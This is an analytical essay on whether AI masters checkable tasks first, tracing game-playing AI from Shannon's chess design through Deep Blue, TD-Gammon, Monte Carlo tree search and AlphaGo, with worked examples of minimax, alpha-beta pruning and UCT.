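# Games, simulators and robots: does the record before language models show that AI masters checkable tasks first?

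## The verifiability claim and the record it must explain

AI programs matched the best backgammon players in the early 1990s, beat the world chess champion in 1997 and beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Over the same decades, robots struggled to handle everyday objects. One popular explanation for this order is that AI first masters tasks whose results are easy to check, a property that people in the field call verifiability. Nobody disputes the result of a finished chess game, for example, but readers can disagree for years about whether a novel is good.

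Claude Shannon published a design for a chess program in 1950, and soon afterwards Arthur Samuel was working on a checkers program that learned. Gerald Tesauro, the IBM researcher who built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that board games demand expert skill but have clear-cut measures of performance, and that a computer can easily simulate the board, apply the rules and determine the winner. Board games therefore offer both a clear result and an environment that software can fully simulate, and much of the argument about verifiability is about which of these explains AI's success at them.

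### Wei's five properties

The explanation got a name in July 2025, in the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. People can also make checking easier by preparing in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics contest, or a thorough set of tests for a programming problem, each later check takes almost no effort.

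From this Wei drew his "verifier's law". The ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He broke verifiability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds at most.
- Scalable checking: one can check many solutions at the same time.
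- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions by how good they are, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's main evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years have every property on the list except continuous reward, and AI has solved most of them. Wei works around the missing property by averaging many right-or-wrong results into a graded score. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly for a reason Wei gives himself, because a benchmark that was slow or contentious to score would have struggled to become popular. Researchers therefore picked checkable tasks and then solved many of them. To find out whether checkability caused the success, we would need to compare tasks that differ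 in these properties, and popular benchmarks include few of those.

### Learning by trial and error

Wei's argument relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

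The reward often comes late. A game of backgammon between people lasts fifty or sixty moves, and a program rewarded only for winning must work out which of those moves helped it win. A reward is sparse when it arrives only after many actions, or only if the agent happens on a rare sequence of them. Designers sometimes add a shaped reward, which is an extra reward for intermediate progress, but the agent may learn to collect it instead of achieving the original goal.

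Two-player games offer another way round the problem. In self-play, a program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents are always about as strong as it is. TD-Gammon started with random moves on both sides, and Tesauro reports that its early games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns. But each game ended with a winner, and the program could learn from that result.

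A later version of TD-Gammon trained in a simulator on close to 1.5 million games, far too many to play on a physical board. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software that reproduces how an environment behaves and in which actions have no real consequences. An experimenter can therefore do things that are impossible in the real world: run many copies in parallel, restart from any chosen state (a practice later disputed in work on Atari games), and sample several outcomes from the same state and action. Vandergrift and colleagues contrast this with deployment, where the agent has a single environment, experiences it in sequence, and faces real consequences for its mistakes while it learns. A person can carry a robot back to its starting place, but they count that as another event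 in the robot's environment, not as rewinding it.

One of their experiments separates the effect of these powers from the effect of having a clear result. They ran a learning algorithm called PQN on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, first with 128 copies of the game and then with one, keeping the rules and the score the same. With one copy, the algorithm learned much more slowly, and its performance also dropped until they adjusted how much experience it gathered between updates. Part of the difference arises because 128 copies produce 128 times as much experience per step, which a single robot in a single room cannot do. Another test used a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. An agent that restarted from random states early in training ended up with a better policy than one that did not, and it kept the advantage after the restarts stopped.

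### Two senses of verifiability

Wei's law can be read in two ways, depending on what "verifiable" means. In the narrow sense, a task is verifiable if it has an outcome that anyone can judge objectively, such as a win, a score or a measured structure. In the broad sense, it must also be possible to check many outcomes in parallel, quickly and with little noise.

Wei's list belongs to the broad sense, as does a formulation by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Willison (2025) reproduced that November. Karpathy asks to what extent an AI can "practice" something, and answers that the environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the AI can start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Only the last condition concerns checking, since the first two describe a simulator or something that does the same job.

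Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build an environment for reinforcement learning, which holds for sudoku but not for table tennis. A finished sudoku grid can be checked without doing anything in the physical world. To find out whether a policy plays table tennis well, somebody has to let it play, and being certain of the score does not make a rally on a real table any faster. Nor does it provide more tables on which to run trials in parallel.

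Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, distinguishes having a clear objective from having data or a simulator. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he gave three marks of a problem that suits AI: an enormous space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator.

The law may be false if taken narrowly. Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, offers prime factorisation as a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed list of prime factors by multiplying them, but no one has found patterns in the problem that a model could learn to exploit, and much of modern cryptography depends on factorisation being hard. Keles thinks a model also needs information about how wrong a wrong answer is. When two chess programs play each other, the results show which changes helped, whereas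 checking a wrong factorisation shows only that it is wrong. He would therefore replace verifiability with "verifiable progress".

Wei could answer that factoring lacks continuous reward, which is on his list. That seems fair, but it means that a clean check is not enough. He could also point to his proviso that the task must be possible to solve. This defence weakens his claim more, because often nobody knows that a task is feasible for AI until some system has done it. If the law exempts every unsolved task until then, no unsolved task can count as evidence against it.

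*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also notes that a task may have exactly one right output for every input and still be intractable to compute. A formula in the paper helps to show how useful a perfect checker is. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is roughly 1 − e^(−*pk*), which reaches 95% when *pk* is about 3. That means about 300 attempts if one in a hundred succeeds, and about three billion if one in a billion does. At one attempt per second, a single machine would need five minutes for the easier task and about 95 years for the harder one. A thousand simulated copies would cut the 95 years to about five weeks.

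The checker is flawless in all of these cases. They differ in how often an attempt succeeds, how many attempts can run at once and how long each takes. A program that learns will beat blind guessing because early successes raise *p*, but it needs some successes, or some graded signal, to start from.

The broad sense has the opposite problem, because it can fit any record. A simulator mostly provides fast, parallel, low-noise checking of a policy, so someone using the broad sense can count every victory in a game as support for verifiability, and can explain every late arrival by finding some respect in which checking was slow or noisy. Wei argues that digital progress has been faster than physical progress because iteration is faster, and he is probably right. But speed of iteration is a property of trials, and if it counts as part of verifiability, no result in robotics can count against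 the law. Grading each task separately on its outcome, simulator, rewards and cost of trials, without considering when AI mastered it, keeps the question open.

### The record

"Beat the best humans" covers different standards, from a match won by resignation to a ranking on a public server. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a short history of game research at Google DeepMind, is the source of the dates for Atari, Go and StarCraft II.

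The most recent case is table tennis. In April 2025 Ace, a robot arm built by Sony, won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. That December it won one of two matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026 it beat seven ranked professionals under official competition rules, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). However, nine cameras positioned around the court give Ace an advantage over any human player, as Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) describes.

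| Task | Date | Standard met | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook took the man-machine world title from Marion Tinsley | Tinsley resigned for health reasons after six draws |
| Backgammon | By 1995 | TD-Gammon lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games | Near-parity, not a win; its doubling of stakes followed a separate formula |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, two wins to one with three draws | Six-game exhibition; purpose-built hardware |
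| Atari | 2015 | DQN learned 49 games from the screen image and matched a professional tester on many | A tester, not a champion, set the human scores; each game needed its own training |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 | Five games against one opponent |
| Poker | 2017 | DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em | Two players at the table |
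| Dota 2 | 2019 | OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions | Reduced choice of playable characters |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of ranked play | A ranking, not a match win over the champion |
| Protein structure | 2020 | AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in CASP14, a blind contest | Needed about 170,000 known structures to learn from |
| Drone racing | 2023 | Swift won most of its races against three champion pilots | One indoor track, known in advance |
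| Table tennis | 2026 | Ace beat seven ranked professionals | Nine cameras around the court |
| Household manipulation | Open | No single contest or score defines human level | Tests differ in objects, rooms and human help |

Several of these results are now only of historical interest. By 2006, chess programs on ordinary computers were decisively beating the best players, and programs on phones can do so today. Chinook's builders proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. AlphaFold has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Progress in robotics is more recent. The roboticist Eric Jang believes the field is early in a steady exponential rise and may go through a scale-up like that of language models in one or two years. This is an informed forecast, and robots' performance at household work will test it.

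The dates are an imperfect test of the claim because they also depend on where people put effort and money. The Deep Blue project ran for eight years, or twelve including the work that preceded IBM's involvement, and its team designed special chips. Computers also became much faster between the top of the table and the bottom, so a late date may mean only that a task needed more computing power. Even so, some of the gaps are hard to explain by how clear the result is. Go and table tennis have winners as definite as those in chess, but Go took 19 years longer than chess and table tennis took 29 years longer.

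### What each factor predicts about the order

If a checkable outcome were sufficient, and effort equal, AI should have mastered chess, Go and table tennis at about the same time. Perhaps it should have mastered loading a dishwasher then too, since anyone can see whether the plates are in the rack and unbroken. The narrow claim, that AI masters checkable tasks before uncheckable ones but can master the checkable ones in any order, is safer as a statement of what AI needs. The table cannot refute that claim, because researchers needed a score to announce a success, so the table could not include a task without one. Moufarek and Bolton write that AI could master any game given a clear objective and enough training, and that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books". Table tennis comes with both, so the lack of them cannot be what held robots back from it for three decades.

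Simulator access gives a more definite order. Board and card games should come first, because software can reproduce their rules exactly. Video games should follow, because they are already software but run more slowly and were not written for experiments. Physical tasks should come last, ranked by how faithfully software can imitate them, so flying a drone should come well before folding laundry with a robotic hand. Simulator access does not explain why Go lagged behind chess, since any computer reproduces both perfectly. Protein structure also fits poorly, because determining a single structure in the laboratory could take years, and the starting point Hassabis describes was decades of accumulated measurements. If stored data can replace a simulator, then a simulator is just one source of experience, and the prediction has to be about experience.

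The frequency of rewards should matter most where everything else stays fixed. The Atari games come close to that, because they share one simulator, one kind of controller and an on-screen score, but some award points often and others hardly ever. If reward frequency matters, AI should master the games with frequent points first, perhaps by years. Reward frequency should matter less between board games, because chess, Go and backgammon all give a result only at the end, and self-play produces that result every time. Dota 2 and StarCraft II require thousands of actions before a result, so AI should master them later than any of these board games.

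Trials can take money and time, wear out equipment and put people in danger. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists the expense of getting reward signals and the availability of training data among the first principles for forecasting what AI will do next. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. He says this limits the speed of progress, because the data takes time to arrive and people may not want to be test subjects. If the burden of running trials is the main constraint, robots should arrive late even for tasks where a stopwatch settles the result, and robots whose mistakes do little harm, such as missing a ball, should arrive before robots whose mistakes break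 crockery.

Trial cost and simulator access are hard to separate, since a good simulator is usually what makes trials cheap. Two kinds of robot experiment do separate them. In one, a team uses no simulator and bears the expense of running every attempt on a real machine. In the other, a team trains its policy in simulation, where attempts cost almost nothing, and then measures how much worse the policy performs on real hardware. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap.

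## Chess to 1997: search with hand-written evaluation

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess partly because its moves and its goal, checkmate, are both "sharply defined". In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backward from the results. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine following one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop partway and judge unfinished games, for which the rules provide no score.

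### Evaluation, minimax and alpha-beta

An evaluation function supplies the missing score. It is a formula or network that estimates how good an unfinished position is. Shannon's example takes White's count of each item below, subtracts Black's, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

| Item counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
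| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weak, so they lower the score. The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one more isolated pawn than Black, and four more legal moves. The score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, which puts White ahead by nearly two pawns.

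The formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, it shows White nine points ahead. Programs therefore keep searching until no captures are left before applying the formula.

To choose a move, the program combines these values by a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the nine resulting positions. For each White move, it keeps the lowest of the three values, because Black will presumably pick the reply that is worst for White. It then plays the move whose lowest value is highest. In the table, the lowest values come from Shannon's example and the others are invented.

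| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +8 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +2 | −6 |

White plays A because move B could lead to +8 only if Black blunders. A deeper search works the same way, alternating minimums and maximums from the last positions back to the first. Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, that a search tries every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack.

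Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has examined A, it knows that White can get at least +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. With C it has to look at two replies before it can stop. In total it evaluates six positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, then C, then A, it would have evaluated all nine.

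Alpha-beta saves far more work in deeper searches. The next table assumes 30 legal moves in every position and, for alpha-beta, perfect move ordering. A half-move is a move by one side.

| Depth in half-moves | Final positions without pruning | With alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | about 1.6 million |

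At its best, alpha-beta lets a program search about twice as deep for the same work. The work still grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of about 5.5 on average for each further half-move.

### Deep Blue

IBM met this growth with special hardware. Deep Blue was a 30-node supercomputer with 16 purpose-built chess chips in each node, and it examined 200 million positions a second on average. At that rate it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the time a player has for a move in a tournament game. By the arithmetic above, this is enough for a depth of about seven half-moves without pruning and about fourteen with perfect pruning. Deep Blue also used search extensions, which follow selected lines further than the rest. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, list these extensions among the reasons for its success, along with the chips, the parallel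 design, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

Deep Blue's evaluation function was a weighted sum of features, like Shannon's, but it had 8,150 adjustable parameters, according to Igami's *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017). The chip's designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of computer play. Grandmasters advised the team, and engineers adjusted the parameters by hand until they were satisfied with how the program played. Four grandmasters also compiled about 4,000 opening positions by hand. The team analysed 700,000 human games as a backup for unusual openings.

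Igami writes that the team did not use data from professional games to set the parameters, which is true of most of them, but the team did experiment with automatic tuning. In 1987 the group behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, fitted evaluation weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that a program that chose the grandmaster's move more often did not necessarily play better. Agreement with an expert is quick to measure, but testing whether a change makes a program stronger requires playing games with it.

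Deep Blue's team could easily check who won a chess game, but checking whether a small change had improved the program took many games. If two versions of a program are nearly equal, one game is little evidence of which is stronger. Distinguishing a version that scores 55% from one that scores 50% takes about 400 games, ignoring draws. At three minutes a move and 40 moves a side, one game lasts four hours, so 400 games would take a single pair of machines about 67 days. Engineers could play faster games or use weaker hardware, but then they were testing something slightly different.

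Wins and losses therefore served mainly to show Deep Blue's engineers what to fix. The program did not learn chess from millions of rewarded games, but it depended heavily on simulation. To choose each move, it exactly simulated moves that nobody had made on a board and examined the resulting positions.

Checkers was similar. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta gave Chinook an alpha-beta search, a hand-tuned evaluation and a database of exact results for endings with few pieces. Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello, which beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997, also searched deeply, but Buro fitted its evaluation weights statistically to millions of positions labelled with game results. Chess engineers were still setting most weights by hand that year. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa found by computation that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw.

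### Backgammon learned by self-play

Deep search was impractical in backgammon. There are 21 distinct rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so every half-move multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Tesauro judged that even the fastest supercomputers could not search far enough to be useful. TD-Gammon instead relied on a much better evaluation function, a neural network trained through self-play.

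The network takes in a position and estimates how likely each side is to win, either normally or with a "gammon", a win worth double. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could move to and takes the best. After each move it changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by a rule called temporal-difference learning:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

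Here w(t) is the set of weights at step t, and Y(t) is the network's estimate at that step. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much a small change in each weight would change the estimate at step k. The constant α keeps the weight changes small, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches.

Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in one step. The 0.60 was probably too low, so the rule adjusts the weights to raise it. If λ is 0.7, the estimate one step earlier counts 0.7 times as much in the adjustment, and the one before that 0.49 times. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the later estimate, Y(t+1). The checkable outcome enters the calculation only then, and over many games its influence spreads back toward the opening.

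The best network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. To improve on this, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, so TD-Gammon also drew on human knowledge. Against top players, TD-Gammon lost a net 13 points over 51 games in 1991 and 7 points over 38 games in 1992, before it nearly tied with a former world champion.

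TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. The program's analysis favoured a different move, and slotting almost disappeared from tournaments. The analysis used "rollouts", in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice. Rollouts let a computer measure the quality of a single move without expert opinion. The best backgammon programs today, which play better than any human, still use networks trained through self-play.

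Self-play worked partly because the dice kept leading the program into new positions, even when it always chose the move it rated highest. Without such variety, a program that plays itself may explore only a few kinds of position and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against its own play. Tesauro notes that researchers had seen this in checkers and Go.

Dice also helped bring games to an end. In a game without chance, two players moving at random might repeat the same moves forever unless the rules forbid it. In backgammon, even random play finishes because of the dice and because the pieces mostly move forward.

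The third advantage is that the chance of winning, which the network has to learn, usually changes only a little when a backgammon position changes a little. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Tesauro adds that a backgammon network first learns simple rules, such as avoiding exposed pieces, and that these alone are enough to beat typical beginners. In chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, a network using equally simple rules might play worse than a beginner.

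### The same learning rule in chess

Sebastian Thrun tested this in the mid-1990s with NeuroChess, which he describes in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*. The program used temporal-difference learning to train a neural network on the final results of chess games. It had two aids that TD-Gammon lacked. A second network, trained on 120,000 expert games, predicted how positions would develop, and many of the training positions came from grandmaster play. NeuroChess played against GNU-Chess, a freely available program with a conventional evaluation function, and both used the same search method.

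NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13%) against GNU-Chess when both searched to depth 2. When GNU-Chess searched to depth 4 and NeuroChess stayed at depth 2, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400. It often brought its queen to the centre in the first few moves, because in the grandmaster games a queen in the centre usually belonged to the winning side. Its network also took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as a good weighted sum, which left less time for search.

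This comparison counts against the verifiability claim. Chess and backgammon have equally definite results, software can simulate both exactly, and the learning rule was essentially the same. Yet it produced a near-champion in backgammon and a weak player in chess. Thrun blamed limited training time, among other things, so more computing might have narrowed the gap. But in that case the missing factor would be computing power, since the results could already be checked perfectly.

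Learning from results did work in chess when the program had a better starting point. A few years later, KnightCap started with a conventional search and the standard piece values. In three days and 308 games against opponents on the internet, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a strong club player but still far below Deep Blue. More than a decade after Deep Blue's victory, the top chess programs still used hand-tuned evaluation functions.

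In shogi, or Japanese chess, hand-tuned programs never got beyond amateur level, according to Igami. Shogi has about 10^71 possible positions, compared with 10^47 in chess. In 2005 Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, began writing Bonanza, a shogi program whose evaluation had 50 million parameters. He fitted them to 50,000 professional games, and Bonanza won the computer championship in 2006. A successor, Ponanza, added self-play from 2014 and beat a reigning human champion in 2017, two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

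Neural networks have since become dominant in chess as well. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the game through self-play in 2017, and Stockfish, the leading conventional program, adopted a neural evaluation function in 2020.

### How much was computing power?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the strength of 31 chess programs, the earliest from 1957, with the number of positions each could examine. They measured strength by Elo rating, which is based on results against rated opponents. Ten times more computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points, enough for a program to score about 80% against a previously equal opponent. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's team had planned its hardware on a similar estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

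The search tree grows exponentially with depth, which helps explain this pattern. If each further half-move multiplies the work by 5.5, ten times the computing adds about 1.35 half-moves. Steady gains in depth therefore require exponential growth in computing.

The 88% can include gains from better software, because computing power rose over the same decades in which programmers found better search methods, wrote better evaluation functions and built larger databases. A regression on computing power alone attributes to it any improvement that rose alongside it. The 88% is therefore not the share of progress that faster computers caused, and the remaining 12% does not measure how much better software contributed. Counting positions also mixes hardware with design, since a program that evaluates each position more carefully examines fewer of them on the same machine.

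Thompson and colleagues recognise that a correlation over time would not normally establish a cause, and they base their causal claim on experiments by people in each field. In chess, the obvious experiment is to give one program more time per move and see whether it wins more often. Because the software stays the same, any improvement comes from the extra computing.

Better software could have made Deep Blue's special hardware unnecessary. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz processor. Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with vastly more computing power. The winner of a chess game was just as easy to identify in 1957 as in 1997, so ease of checking cannot explain why beating the champion took another forty years.

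## Go, 1997–2017: the same check, two decades later

Like chess, Go has a definite winner and a computer can simulate it exactly, but AI took 19 years longer to master it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected block of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every stone still on the board and every empty point those stones surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud score a small example in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, where Black has 21 points and White has 28 plus a bonus of 5.5, so White wins by 12.5.

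A computer can do this count almost instantly if it knows which stones are "dead", meaning certain to be captured. People usually stop playing before they have settled every boundary, and agree on which stones are dead. Programs can do without this agreement if they play on or use stricter scoring rules that give a result for any position.

In Go, the weaker player can start with a handicap of extra stones on the board, normally nine at most. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won by six points, as he recalled in a conference talk, *Computer Go Research* (Müller, 2015).

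Programs had looked stronger in exhibition matches. Each year the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, played young people, often trainee professionals. The winning program needed 17 stones to beat one of them in 1991, and in 1997 Handtalk won with 11. But in 1998 Handtalk lost to Jean-loup Gailly, a mid-level amateur, even with 17 stones. The trainees were much stronger players than Gailly, so playing strength alone cannot explain these results. Müller and Gailly probably knew more about the mistakes that programs make.

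### Too many moves, or no way to judge a position?

People often attribute Go's difficulty to the number of possible moves. A player has about 200 legal moves per turn in Go and 37 in chess, and a game lasts around 300 turns in Go and 57 in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey. With 200 moves per turn, three minutes of search at Deep Blue's speed would cover every line for only four or five half-moves, or about nine with perfect pruning. But *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) notes that the effect of a Go move may appear only 50 or 100 moves later.

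The other explanation is that nobody could write a good evaluation function. Counting pieces and available moves gives a reasonable estimate of who is ahead in chess, checkers and Othello, but Gelly and Silver call such measures "next to worthless" in Go. All stones are alike, and their worth depends on which groups will survive. Programmers tried to capture this with databases of thousands of hand-made patterns and with separate searches for captures. After 30 years of such work, programs judged positions no better than weak amateurs did.

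The 9-by-9 board that beginners use helps to separate the two explanations. A player never has more than 81 legal moves on it, and *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives the number of possible positions as about 10^38, compared with 10^45 in chess. Even so, programs played it at a weak amateur level until 2006. Backgammon has even more possibilities per half-move than Go, yet TD-Gammon came close to the best human players. Both cases support the paper's view that evaluation is the "bigger problem". Board size still mattered, since the method that eventually worked reached professional level on the small board years before it did on the large one.

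Chess programmers had used human knowledge to estimate the final result from an unfinished position. Go experts had such knowledge of their game too, but could not turn it into a formula. The statistician I. J. Good had expected this in 1965, when he wrote that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious" than those of chess.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first real advance was to judge a position by random play instead of an evaluation function. The program plays the position out to the end thousands of times, with random moves for both sides, and counts the score each time. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random play leads to a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, so the program prefers A.

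A single playout is almost worthless because both sides play terribly, but the average of many is more informative. If a position is about even, the typical sampling error is five percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000. Playouts thus let a program use the check at the end of the game to evaluate positions in the middle. This requires a simulator that can restart from the current position as often as needed, and the program runs the check thousands of times for each real move.

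The simulator and the check were not enough by themselves. In 1993, Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program based on random playouts, and it played much worse than conventional programs. Random opponents often miss the one reply that refutes a bad move, so a move that would fail against any competent player can still have a high average score. Running more playouts makes that average more precise but does not remove the bias.

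In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a search tree, which gradually concentrates the simulations on the strongest moves for each side. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing a promising move at each stored position, until it reaches a position that the tree does not contain.
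2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Playout: it plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends, and counts the score.
4. Update: it adds the win or loss to the record of every stored position it passed through.

The difficult step is selection. A program that always picks the move with the best record may abandon a good move after one unlucky playout, while a program that tries all moves equally wastes most of its time. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule called UCT, which chooses the move with the highest value of

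Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the share of simulations won after move *a* in position *s*, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number that continued with move *a*. The second term is a bonus for moves with few trials, and the constant *c* sets its size. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, and *c* is 1:

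| Move | Wins / simulations | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten simulations give little evidence about it. If C then loses four times in a row, its total falls to 0.86 and the program switches to B. If *c* were 0.2, the program would have chosen A from the start.

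When time runs out, the program plays a move it has simulated many times, even if another has a slightly better win percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that won 7 of 10 simulations with one that won 65,000 of 100,000. The second is safer despite its lower percentage.

With unlimited simulations, UCT's estimates converge on the values a complete minimax search would find. The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes, and practical programs needed further shortcuts. MoGo, one of the first strong programs of this kind, also recorded how often each move appeared anywhere in a winning playout, which gave it some information about moves it had not yet tried as the next move. With this addition, MoGo played best with *c* set to zero.

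Progress was rapid at first, as the falling handicaps show:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Young trainee | 11 | Won |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, amateur | 29 | Lost |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, top professional | 7 | Won |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, professional | 6 | Won |
| By 2014 | Crazy Stone | Top professional | 4 | Won |
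| 2015 | Zen | Zhou Junxun | 4 | Lost |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | None | Won 5–0 |

Improvement in Go programs had slowed before AlphaGo. Müller reported in his 2015 talk that most programs could work out one fight over whether a group would survive, but not two at the same time. Professionals beat Zen 6–0 on the small board in 2012 because they could follow the critical lines of play further ahead.

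### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but changed how it chose moves to explore and how it judged the positions it reached. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network, which gives each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a position.

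The team first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then improved a copy of the network through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and zero for every move before the end. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

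The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised their results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so 30 million positions from about 160,000 games contain only about 160,000 separate results. To fix this, the team had the policy network play 30 million new games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising.

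This episode bears directly on the verifiability claim because the human games already had undisputed results but were too few. The simulator made up the shortage by producing games more cheaply than any group of human players could.

During a game, AlphaGo's search picks the move with the highest value of Q(s, a) + u(s, a). As in UCT, Q is the average result so far, but the bonus *u* is now proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the probability from the policy network. A move with a probability of 40% therefore starts with a bonus 40 times as large as that of a move with a probability of 1%, and the search spends little time on most of the 200 legal moves.

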